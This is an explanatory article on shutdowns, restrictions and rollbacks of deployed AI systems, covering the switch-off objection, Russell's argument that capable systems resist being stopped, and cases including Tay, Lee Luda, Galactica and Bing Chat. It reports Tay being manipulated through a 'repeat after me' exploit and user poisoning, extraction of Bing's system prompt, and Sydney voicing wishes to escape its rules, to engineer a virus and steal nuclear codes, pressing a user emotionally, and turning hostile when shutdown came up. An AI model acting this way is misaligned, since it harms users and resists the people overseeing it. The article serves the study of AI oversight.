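# Shutdowns, pauses and rollbacks of deployed AI systems

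## The switch-off objection and how to measure a withdrawal

Companies and public authorities have many times taken AI systems out of use after people had begun to rely on them. Some were chatbots that their makers pulled within days of release, and others were automated decision systems that had run for years. A withdrawal is any step that takes all or part of a deployed AI system out of use, and a system is deployed if it already does work for real users. A withdrawal can be permanent or last only an hour, and the company that built the system or a government can order it.

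These cases matter to an old argument about AI risk. Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The switch-off objection is the reply that AI poses no catastrophic risk because people can turn off a system that misbehaves.

### The objection and the main reply

The idea goes back to the first years of electronic computing. Alan Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme, said that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

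Later writers have relied much more heavily on the off switch. In March 2017, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* that every story of an AI apocalypse depends on a long chain of ifs and fails if any one of them fails. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, whose chain starts with people building an AI as intelligent as themselves, continues with that AI improving itself and consuming resources, and ends with "if we fail to pull the plug". He also quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who thought people would notice the trouble and asked, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" Shermer added that AI had developed slowly, which left time to build in checks at each stage. The premise of slow development has held up less well than the rest of his argument.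 The objection remains popular, and the forum essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* summarizes a later version as "Just turn the computer off, bro".

In its strongest form, the objection is roughly that an AI model does nothing unless computers run it, and those computers sit in buildings, use electricity and belong to someone. The developers of many leading models also keep control of the copies and let customers reach them only over the internet, so one company can cut off all its customers at once. On this view, catastrophic harm would take time to build up, and people would notice. The switch would not have to be perfect, because if Shermer is right about the chain of ifs, a decent chance of stopping the system at each stage already makes the whole scenario improbable. Companies also do shut systems down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute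 for AI Policy and Strategy, that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica within three days.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), adapted from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replies that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A superintelligent system, he argues, would therefore already have thought of the switch and taken steps against it, even if it had no wish to stay alive.

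That reply concerns future machines that resist being switched off. But Schmidt's question also assumes that people will notice a problem in time, choose to act, and be able to stop everything that needs stopping. Any of these assumptions could fail even with a passive system. Turing himself gave a reason to doubt that people will notice in time. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares his talk with that of the mathematician Douglas Hartree, who told listeners in the same series that a computer only carries out what its programmer has thought out for it. Turing agreed that the machine does only what people order it to do, but he saw no need to suppose that they know the consequences of their orders.

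### What an operator can turn off

"Turning off the AI" can refer to several different acts, because a chatbot or similar product has several separate parts.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs are what its developers want. The result is a very large file, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. If a company deletes its own copy, copies on other people's machines are unaffected. For this reason O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with openly released weights from their scheme and call restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". Restrictions on a closed model become just as hard to enforce if a thief leaks its weights.

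The service is the layer above the weights, made up of the computers that run the model and the software that receives requests and returns answers. The public usually reaches it through a website or an app, while other companies use an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests to the model. Turning off the service stops all of this but leaves the weights untouched, so the company can bring the same model back whenever it likes. O'Brien and colleagues separate three acts that people often confuse: pulling a model from the market, cutting the power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, and destroying the model's data and equipment, which is the only one of the three that gets rid of the weights.

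The system prompt is ordinary text that gives a model the operator's standing instructions before any user's message, such as which tone to take, which subjects to avoid or what name to answer to. An operator can rewrite it without any new training, which makes it about the easiest thing to change when a chatbot misbehaves. But the weights stay the same, so any tendency in them that the old instructions brought out remains.

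An operator can also turn off one function, such as making images, searching the web or running code. O'Brien and colleagues list subtler limits: a developer can reduce how much text a model considers at once, reset each conversation after a set number of exchanges, filter out dangerous answers, or stop the model from using other software. Finally, the operator can close one channel. For example, it can turn off the chatbot on a social network while keeping the same model available in its own app and in its business customers' products.

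### Four kinds of withdrawal

Most withdrawals fall under one of four terms:

- A shutdown takes the whole service offline.
- A restriction leaves the service running but removes or limits some function.
- A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one.
- A retirement is the planned, permanent end of access to a model.

O'Brien and colleagues use a different scheme with five categories. The first four restrict who may use the model, how often they may use it, what the model can do, and what customers may use it for. The fifth is shutdown. Rollback has no category of its own but appears as a fallback, and one decision can combine it with a restriction. In one of their invented examples, a company learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the current model available only to customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone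 else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

Engineers like rollbacks because they are quick. Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a Google guide to running reliable online services, observes that returning to the old release often ends the trouble for users much faster than writing and shipping a corrected one. Engineers still have to find the cause afterwards. Rolling back an AI model only works if the old version is free of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues consider the case where nobody is sure of that and the developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

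Unlike the other kinds of withdrawal, a retirement need not follow any harm. Companies retire models because newer ones have replaced them. Retiring a model is also different from destroying it, since a company can end all access and still keep the weights.

### Three times and a measure of completeness

Engineers who run large websites already have a way to time failures. Sachto divides the time a service is failing its users into two parts. Time to detection lasts until a person learns of the problem, including every delay along the way. If error logs are collected five minutes late, every alarm that depends on them is five minutes late too. Time to repair runs from when a person sees the alarm until users are happy again. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, adds that the damage depends on how quickly the service gets worse in the meantime.

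For AI withdrawals, it is useful to split the repair period into the time taken to agree to act and the time taken to act. Nobody debates whether to restore a crashed website, but people may know for a long time that a chatbot which pleases millions of users is giving some others dangerous advice before they agree to do anything. This split gives three intervals in total.

Detection time runs from the start of the harmful behaviour until someone able to act knows of it. A user who spots the problem in the first hour does not end the detection time unless the complaint reaches a person with the power to stop the system. The first warning may come from outside the developer, and O'Brien and colleagues want developers to follow user reports and the news, as well as monitor and repeatedly test released models themselves. They explain that testing before release will miss some problems because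 some faults appear only when a model meets other systems or inventive attackers, and because long after release users may find ways to extend what a model can do.

Decision time runs from that knowledge to the decision to withdraw. The obstacles at this stage are mostly commercial. A shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model and drive those customers to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues think a sudden loss of service could lead to deaths in some industries. They worry that developers will grow less willing to pull models as more businesses depend on them. Tay and Galactica are weaker precedents for this reason, because they were withdrawn before many customers could build anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues propose making the decision in advance. A developer can set thresholds that trigger a stop automatically, or give many people the authority to order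 one, as Toyota did by letting any production-line worker pull a cord to pause the line.

Execution time is the time from the decision until the withdrawal has taken effect. This is the part that most resembles flipping a switch. Automation can shorten it but not eliminate it because, as Sachto notes, even an automatic fix takes a while to reach users.

The second measure of a withdrawal, after speed, is completeness, which is how much of the system and its harmful behaviour was removed across channels, countries, versions and copies. A company might stop a chatbot on its website within minutes but leave the same model available through the API. Sometimes a company will leave a gap on purpose. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past a company's safeguards. The company considers keeping its most trusted customers connected, but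 cuts them off too because the attackers could break into their accounts and continue. The leaked model stays in circulation even after the company has cut off all these customers.

### Putting the pieces together

These quantities combine into a rough formula:

harm = rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time) + harm that continues after a partial stop

The rate is the harm the system does per hour while it runs unchecked. Google Cloud's *Know thy enemy*, a guide to ranking risks, similarly measures a failure's impact by how long it is expected to last.

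Suppose a chatbot produces 100 harmful outputs an hour, and the company takes 10 hours to find out, 4 hours to decide what to do and 2 hours to carry out the decision. The formula gives 1,600 harmful outputs over 16 hours. The table compares a few ways the same incident could have gone.

| Invented scenario | Detection (hours) | Decision (hours) | Execution (hours) | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
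| Original incident | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1,600 |
| Execution time halved | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Decision time halved | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Detection time halved | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1,100 |
| Original times, but a tenth of the behaviour continues for 30 days | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8,800 |

Halving the execution time prevents 100 harmful outputs, and halving the detection time prevents 500. Each hour saved prevents the same number of outputs, so detection matters most in this invented example because it takes longest. A switch that worked instantly would still leave 1,400 of the 1,600 harmful outputs. The gap between detection and execution times can be even larger in real incidents. One of the risks on Sachto's list is a faulty release that nobody notices for a day and that engineers then quickly roll back.

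The bottom row of the table is the most worrying. If a tenth of the behaviour survives the withdrawal, the chatbot continues to produce 10 harmful outputs an hour, or 7,200 over 30 days. In less than a week, these outnumber the harmful outputs from the entire original incident. A company could respond very fast by ordinary standards and still do most of the damage afterwards, through the behaviour it failed to stop.

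The formula assumes a steady rate, but a fault that spreads from user to user gets worse by the hour, so the last hours before the stop do the most harm. It also leaves out the harm that the withdrawal does to people who relied on the system. A more serious problem is that it treats every output as equally bad. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that explains how to design a new pathogen, where the damage may be done once the text has reached the user. They say the same of the theft of a model's weights. A single event can be enough to cause harms of this kind, so a switch helps only if it works before the event, for instance as an automatic filter that blocks the answer.

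## Taking a chatbot or demo offline: Tay, Lee Luda and Galactica

The switch-off objection should be strongest for a new chatbot that one company runs on its own computers, because its faults tend to appear in public, few people depend on it yet, and the company can end the service without asking anyone. Microsoft's Tay, Scatter Lab's Lee Luda and Meta's Galactica all fit this description, and their makers took all three offline within about three weeks of launch. Even so, Tay came back by accident six days later, and anyone can still download Galactica.

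### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay wrote in the voice of a teenage girl and was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Its Chinese forerunner, XiaoIce, had some 40 million users, according to *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, published two days after Tay's launch. Microsoft wanted to find out whether the same idea would work in a very different culture.

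Tay talked with Twitter users and used their replies to refine its own conversation, according to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Tay's website advertised this with the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Some users took advantage of this to teach the bot racism. Anyone could also make Tay repeat a message by tweeting it with the words "repeat after me", according to *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, a student newspaper. Microsoft's apology mentions only a "specific vulnerability", and The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not explain what it was.

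Tay probably both repeated abuse that users dictated and learned from them to produce its own. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes an account that began parroting users within hours and ended up producing racially and politically charged tweets of its own. Microsoft could have stopped the dictated tweets by removing the repeat function and leaving everything else running, but to undo what Tay had learned, it would have needed to go back to a version from before the launch.

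Microsoft at first left Tay running and soon began deleting its inflammatory tweets, according to a history of the bot in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports on AI failures. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected that staff were also writing or editing new tweets, because Tay gave several users almost the same reply condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world. If so, Microsoft tried at least two partial fixes before suspending Tay. Neither could keep up with the bot, which posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours of its release. That is an average of about 100 a minute, far too many for a few people to read.

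In its last tweet before the shutdown, Tay told users that it needed sleep and would see them soon. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces the tweet and adds that many of the more offensive ones had gone from the account. Microsoft's deletions included a call for genocide, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. But reporters had already seen the tweets, and their descriptions and copies remained. Some of the milder posts survive word for word in news articles, such as "i love feminism now", which IBTimes UK reprinted. Deleting a tweet does nothing about the people who have already read it or the screenshots they have taken. xAI faced the same limit in 2025 when it deleted antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok.

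In its first statement, Microsoft attributed the tweets to Tay's learning and to the kinds of conversation some people were having with it. Lee accepted more of the blame in his apology. He wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He also said that developers cannot fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes, often in public.

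Detection was quick, since the abuse started within hours and anyone could see it. Microsoft was deleting tweets before it suspended the account, so it already knew of the problem for some time. That interval counts as decision time, and Microsoft spent it on partial fixes. The company did not say when it decided to shut Tay down, so nobody outside can divide the 16 hours exactly into detection, decision and execution time. Suspending one Twitter account should take minutes at most, so execution time was probably a tiny share of the total.

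### Tay's accidental return

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay was back at around 3 a.m. US Eastern time on 30 March, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*. Microsoft told CNBC that it had inadvertently put the bot online during testing, Fortune (2016) reported.

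The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reports that the engineers had stopped the racist and sexist remarks by then, but a new fault appeared at once. Tay got stuck in a loop, replying to itself and a few other accounts. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, swamping the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. It also posted a boast about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Microsoft made the account private that morning. The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016) quotes a company statement that Tay "remains offline while we make adjustments".

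Microsoft kept Tay in working order after the shutdown so that its engineers could repair it, but one mistake during a test made it public again. Tay did nothing to resist the shutdown or cause its own return. Any company that keeps a system runnable to fix and relaunch later faces the same risk, and needs a safeguard against an early restart, such as removing the test version's access to the public account.

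Microsoft never brought Tay back permanently. It released a successor called Zo in December 2016 and retired it in 2019. Zo avoided subjects such as politics and religion. XiaoIce stayed in service in China throughout. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began to threaten and insult users in 2023, the company badly wanted to keep the product, and it limited the service instead of taking it offline.

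### Lee Luda

Lee Luda's most serious fault was in its data before launch, whereas Tay went wrong because of what users sent it afterwards. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). By early January people were complaining that it used vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist language, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* recounts, and Scatter Lab suspended the service about three weeks after launch.

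Lee Luda mostly replied with messages that real women had sent to other people. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages that some 600,000 users of its other apps had exchanged on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. The company also gave it a store of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which it chose its replies.

Scatter Lab got the messages through two apps, Text At and Science of Love. People submitted their private chats to Science of Love to get dating advice. The company did not delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in these chats before using them to build the chatbot. Kim (2021) wrote in The Korea Times that the origin of the data became known after Lee Luda started giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Since a chat involves at least two people, the data must also have included people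 who had never installed either app and had no chance to refuse.

Suspending the chatbot stopped it from repeating these messages to new users, but Scatter Lab had already posted some of them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The AI model files it kept there from October 2019 to January 2021, mostly before Lee Luda launched, included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy authority, found 22 first names and 34 locations in the messages, along with details of people's gender and relationships. Taking the chatbot off Facebook Messenger did not remove any copies that GitHub visitors had made.

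The commission opened its inquiry on 12 January. The next day, several organisations demanded a thorough investigation and strict punishment, Asia Economy reported. The main legal question was whether users had agreed to this use of their chats. Scatter Lab pointed to a clause on "New Service Development" in the terms for logging in to its apps, but the commission decided that users could not have guessed from those words that their messages would be used for a chatbot. It also found that the company had collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

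On 28 April, about 100 days after the inquiry began, the commission found eight violations and fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about US$92,900. Jo writes in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that this was the first time South Korea had penalised an AI company for the indiscriminate use of personal data. The fine was about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company had used, which seems unlikely to deter a better-funded developer.

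Scatter Lab withdrew Lee Luda reasonably quickly if the fault was the chatbot's offensive language. The complaints became a public controversy in about two weeks, and the service stopped roughly a week later. The response was much slower if the fault was the use of private messages. Detection time is also hard to define in that case, because Scatter Lab knew where its data came from and could have acted from the start. Nobody who knew about the practice objected until the chatbot exposed it by accident. Objections might have come much later if Scatter Lab had first removed the names and bank details.

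Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda in October 2022 on its own messaging app, Nutty, with a model that composed new sentences instead of selecting existing ones. Users brought a class action over their data. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, lists a judgment of 12 June 2025 by the Seoul Eastern District Court as under appeal.

### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, presented it as an answer to information overload, since scientists publish far more than anyone can read. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. About 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest from computer code, encyclopedias and other reference works. They hoped that a model that could store, combine and reason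 about this material would write literature reviews, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles on request, and would eventually replace search engines as the way people access scientific literature.

Some of Galactica's results were good for the time. When the team asked for well-known equations by name, the largest version wrote 68.2% correctly, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, compared with 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM.

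The same paper explains why Galactica made things up. A search engine finds stored documents, but Galactica had only its weights, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a model may blend together the information in them. Galactica also predicted its references. The team marked each citation in the training data with the title of the cited paper, and the model learned to produce a title that fitted the surrounding text, with no check that the paper existed. Compared with the alphanumeric codes the team also tried, titles gave more accurate citations overall but made the smaller models more likely to invent a source.

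The team had also tested Galactica on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The largest version chose the right answer only 26% of the time. It beat the other models in the comparison, but the team called this score low and concluded that better training data alone would not solve the problem. They listed a way to verify that a model's output is factual as future work, and called it critical for real applications.

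On the day Meta put a demo of Galactica on the web, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, tweeted that anyone could type in a text and get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Within hours, scientists were sharing biased and incorrect results, MIT Technology Review reported. Galactica had invented papers and attributed some of them to real researchers. It wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about protein complexes or the speed of light. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the magazine's point that readers can easily recognise space bears as fiction but not errors in a subject they don't know well.

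On 17 November the Galactica team tweeted its thanks for the feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Most accounts say the demo was removed three days after launch, though *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* says two.

LeCun's response was less gracious than the official statement. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he tweeted. He also approvingly linked to a post that blamed Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, for the loss of a useful demo. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* that people had mistaken a research project for a product. She said Galactica made things up less often than other models because of its scientific training,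 and that Meta had closed the demo so that it would not mislead people into using it.

Galactica's lead author criticized the project more harshly than Pineau did. In a comment that Willison (2023) published, he said that a team of eight was overstretched and had released a "demo of a base model without checks". A base model has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to answer people helpfully or to refuse some requests. The team had put four disclaimers about false output on the demo and assumed that visitors would use it in good faith. It also hoped to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists tried questions far outside the model's field, and he concluded that the team "should have known better".

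The critics objected to both the technology and the way Meta had promoted it. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that people still did not understand that such systems cannot, in principle, work the way their promoters claim. The Columbia blogger objected mainly to LeCun trying to blame outsiders for Meta's own decision. He doubted that the critics had misrepresented Galactica any more than LeCun had in his launch tweet. But he found such programs impressive and wanted Meta to put the demo back, so even the company's critics did not all agree that it had to come down.

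The critics were right that Galactica stated falsehoods with confidence, since Meta's own paper had reported the problem. It is harder to say whether this justified a shutdown. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later with the same weakness, admitted it in the announcement and left the service online. Within two months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Meta had raised expectations that Galactica could not meet. That and the public embarrassment probably influenced its decision more than any measurement of harm did.

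Detecting Galactica's fault took almost no time, because Meta knew of it before launch and examples reached the public within hours. Nearly all of the next two or three days went to deciding whether to close the demo. Closing it was presumably quick, but the demo was only one way to use the model.

### Removing a demo and removing published weights

When Meta closed the Galactica demo, people who used the model through a web browser lost access to it. But Meta had also published the weights, so people who had downloaded them could keep running the model. Taylor and colleagues had limited the size of the largest version so that it would fit on a single server with high-end graphics chips.

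The weights were deliberately left up, and the tweet that ended the demo said the models were still available to researchers who wanted to study them or reproduce the paper's results. In practice, access was wider. On 29 November, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) wrote in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the model's code was still available for anyone to use.

The revision history of Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022), the largest version's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows how uneven the withdrawal was. The page had its own widget, a box in which visitors could try the model without downloading it. A Hugging Face employee disabled the widget on 18 November, a day after Meta had paused the official demo. The files stayed where they were, and more than three years later people could still get Galactica in several places:

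- Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B*, the current description of the largest version on Hugging Face, showed 701 downloads in the month before late July 2026. It warns that the model often makes things up.
- PyPI, the main public library of Python software, still offered a package in July 2026 that loads the model in a few lines of code.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud service listed the smallest version in its model catalogue in May 2026, under the title Hugging Face's *facebook-galactica-125m*.
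- A Hugging Face user, jacobthebanana, in *galactica-6.7b*, had converted a medium-sized version to another format and published the result. The weights take up about 13 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a cheap USB stick.

Researchers also kept using the model. *SciDFM* (2024), published almost two years after the demo closed, compares its own, newer language model for science with two sizes of Galactica.

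Closing the demo still took Galactica away from casual visitors, who were the most likely to mistake an invented reference for a real one. Running the weights takes some technical skill, so people who do it are more likely to know the model's limits. If Meta's aim was to stop misleading the general public, as Pineau said, a partial withdrawal was a sensible way to do it.

Taking the demo offline would have been a poor response to a model that could help someone build a weapon, since the people who most wanted that help would be willing to set up a server and run the model themselves. Meta could have deleted Galactica's files from Hugging Face, and other sites might have done the same if Meta had asked. But private copies would have remained, and Meta could not withdraw permission from the people who held them, because it had published Galactica under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence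 for non-commercial use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer reliably control who runs the model.

Meta was more careful with its next major language model, Llama, in February 2023, and required researchers to fill in a form to get the weights. When someone asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". About a week after the release, someone posted a download link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, which let people get them without Meta's approval.

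## Limiting a service that stays online: Bing Chat and Gemini image generation

In February 2023, Microsoft restricted Bing Chat instead of taking it offline. It limited the length of conversations, then gradually raised the limit. A year later, Google also kept its Gemini chatbot online after it generated inaccurate images of people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and began restoring the feature six months later.

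### The Sydney conversations

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The preview included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft had planned the announcement for late February but moved it forward to counter Google's chatbot Bard, according to sources cited in Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*.

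"Sydney" was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. A user, Kevin Liu, tricked it into printing what appeared to be its system prompt, and Willison (2023) quoted part of the text on 9 February. The text required the model to identify itself as Bing Search and to keep the name Sydney secret. Testers soon used the name for the moody, argumentative character that appeared in some of their conversations.

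The best-known of these conversations took place on the evening of 14 February, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose questioned the chatbot for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) describes two personas. One was like a cheerful but erratic reference librarian. The other emerged after Roose steered the conversation towards personal subjects and asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and alive. When Roose pressed further, it wrote that the things it might want included engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter then deleted the message, but Roose had already read it.

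After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When he said he was happily married, it told him he was not, and it kept returning to the subject despite his attempts to change it. Roose admits that he deliberately pushed the chatbot beyond normal use and that most people would never use a search engine this way.

The chatbot was also hostile to other testers. It insulted the face, teeth and posture of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, and compared him to Hitler. *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023) reports that the insults began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down because of its mistakes. The chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its rules on Twitter, that those rules were more important than not harming him. The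 newsletter *AI #1* suggests that this exchange started the affair. In another exchange, which Pringle (2023) reported on 14 February, the chatbot lamented having to be Bing Search.

Bing Chat turned abusive at the mention of being shut down, but it could only write messages. Roose noted that it had no means of carrying out the hacking it described, and nothing it had written made it harder for Microsoft to limit the service. Its behavior is therefore little evidence against the switch-off objection.

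### Why long conversations went wrong

According to GeekWire, Microsoft published its explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, on Wednesday 15 February, the night before Roose's column appeared. Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-generated answers were positive, but that in chats of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft attributed this to very long chats, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes copying the tone of the person writing to it.

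Length matters because the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text the model receives as a chat goes on. A language model of this kind has no memory of a chat apart from its text. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the system prompt followed by the conversation so far, and the model predicts what comes next. If the prompt has 500 words and each turn (one question and one reply) adds 150, the prompt makes up 77% of the text after one turn, 40% after five, 18% after 15 and 6% after 50.

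These percentages don't directly measure influence, since developers can train a model to give its instructions extra weight. But a model also learns from its training data that texts tend to continue as they began. After 20 heated turns, another heated reply may be the most likely continuation, even if the conversation starts with a few lines of instructions to be polite. The model's own replies add to the effect, because each odd answer becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one.

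Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that in long chats the model failed to distinguish the user's messages from its own, so it sometimes continued the user's side of an argument instead of answering it. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that the further a user teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

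Roose's conversation fits this account fairly well. Late in the evening he changed the subject and asked for help buying a garden rake. The chatbot gave him sensible advice and some links, then went back to declaring its love. The earlier messages were still part of the text and outweighed one practical question, whereas a new chat would have removed them all.

Conversation length does not explain all of the chatbot's failures. At the very start, it refused to give Roose its code name, but when he guessed "Sydney" it asked how he knew, so the secrecy rule was already failing. In von Hagen's case, the chatbot had found out from outside the chat that he had posted its rules. Because it could search the web, it could bring hostile or misleading material into even a short conversation.

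### The limits on conversation length

Scott told Roose on 15 February that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reports that from Friday 17 February, users had to start a new topic after five turns and were limited to 50 turns a day. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft explained that the earlier text had to be cleared at the end of each session so that the model would not get confused. It added that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

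Microsoft could introduce the cap quickly largely because it was simple. Software could enforce the five-turn limit by counting, without interpreting the conversation, and nobody had to retrain the model. Parakhin called forced restarts the fastest fix, though not the best one.

Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from discussing certain subjects. Fortune (2023) reported that by 22 February it was politely declining technical questions about its own workings that it would have answered a week earlier. Questions about its feelings or about Sydney got the same stock reply. Warren found its answers very basic compared with before and noted that it refused many requests.

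Many users disliked the cap, and in a Twitter poll that Parakhin ran, 94% of the 64 people who voted wanted more than the six turns he was considering. Microsoft began to relax it within days:

| From (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
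| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| Later still | 20 | 200 |

When Microsoft first raised the limit, it promised to bring back longer chats, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes that promise. Microsoft made some of the later increases with little notice. Neowin relied on online reports for *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, and its *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* describes a brief drop from eight turns back to six, which Parakhin called a "regression". Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi announced the increase to ten turns in a tweet reproduced by Digital Trends, where he said the engineers' steady progress had given the company confidence to expand testing.

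The session limit had doubled in 19 days. It then rose to 15 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, and Windows Central later reported a limit of 20. Microsoft had said the trouble began at 15 questions, so by then it could no longer rely on the cap alone to prevent it.

### Complaints from India three months earlier

Microsoft learned of the problem about a week after launching the preview, which was slower than with Tay but still quick. Mehdi told Allyn that the company had not quite predicted such use because its own staff had not held hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot during development. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

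People outside the lab had apparently discovered these problems already. On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. It had responded as if offended to a comparison with a robot, and when Gupta mentioned reporting it, it replied that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023) could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine but found them similar to what Roose and others had seen (*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Marcus points to another complaint from 5 December in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*

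Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, quotes a forum user who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed, and a Microsoft customer service representative who did not recognise the problem and asked whether the post had anything to do with Bing. In February, Parakhin tweeted that nobody had complained about such behaviour during a year of tests in several countries, but he later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some reports. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy of the thread survives (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*).

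If the posts are genuine, the harmful behaviour started at least 12 weeks before Microsoft publicly explained it. The posts don't quite support Marcus's inference that the company had known in November, because the representative who answered on the forum could not tell which product the complaint concerned, and there is no sign that the complaint reached anyone able to act. On this evidence, detection took about three months instead of one week, mostly because nobody followed up the complaint.

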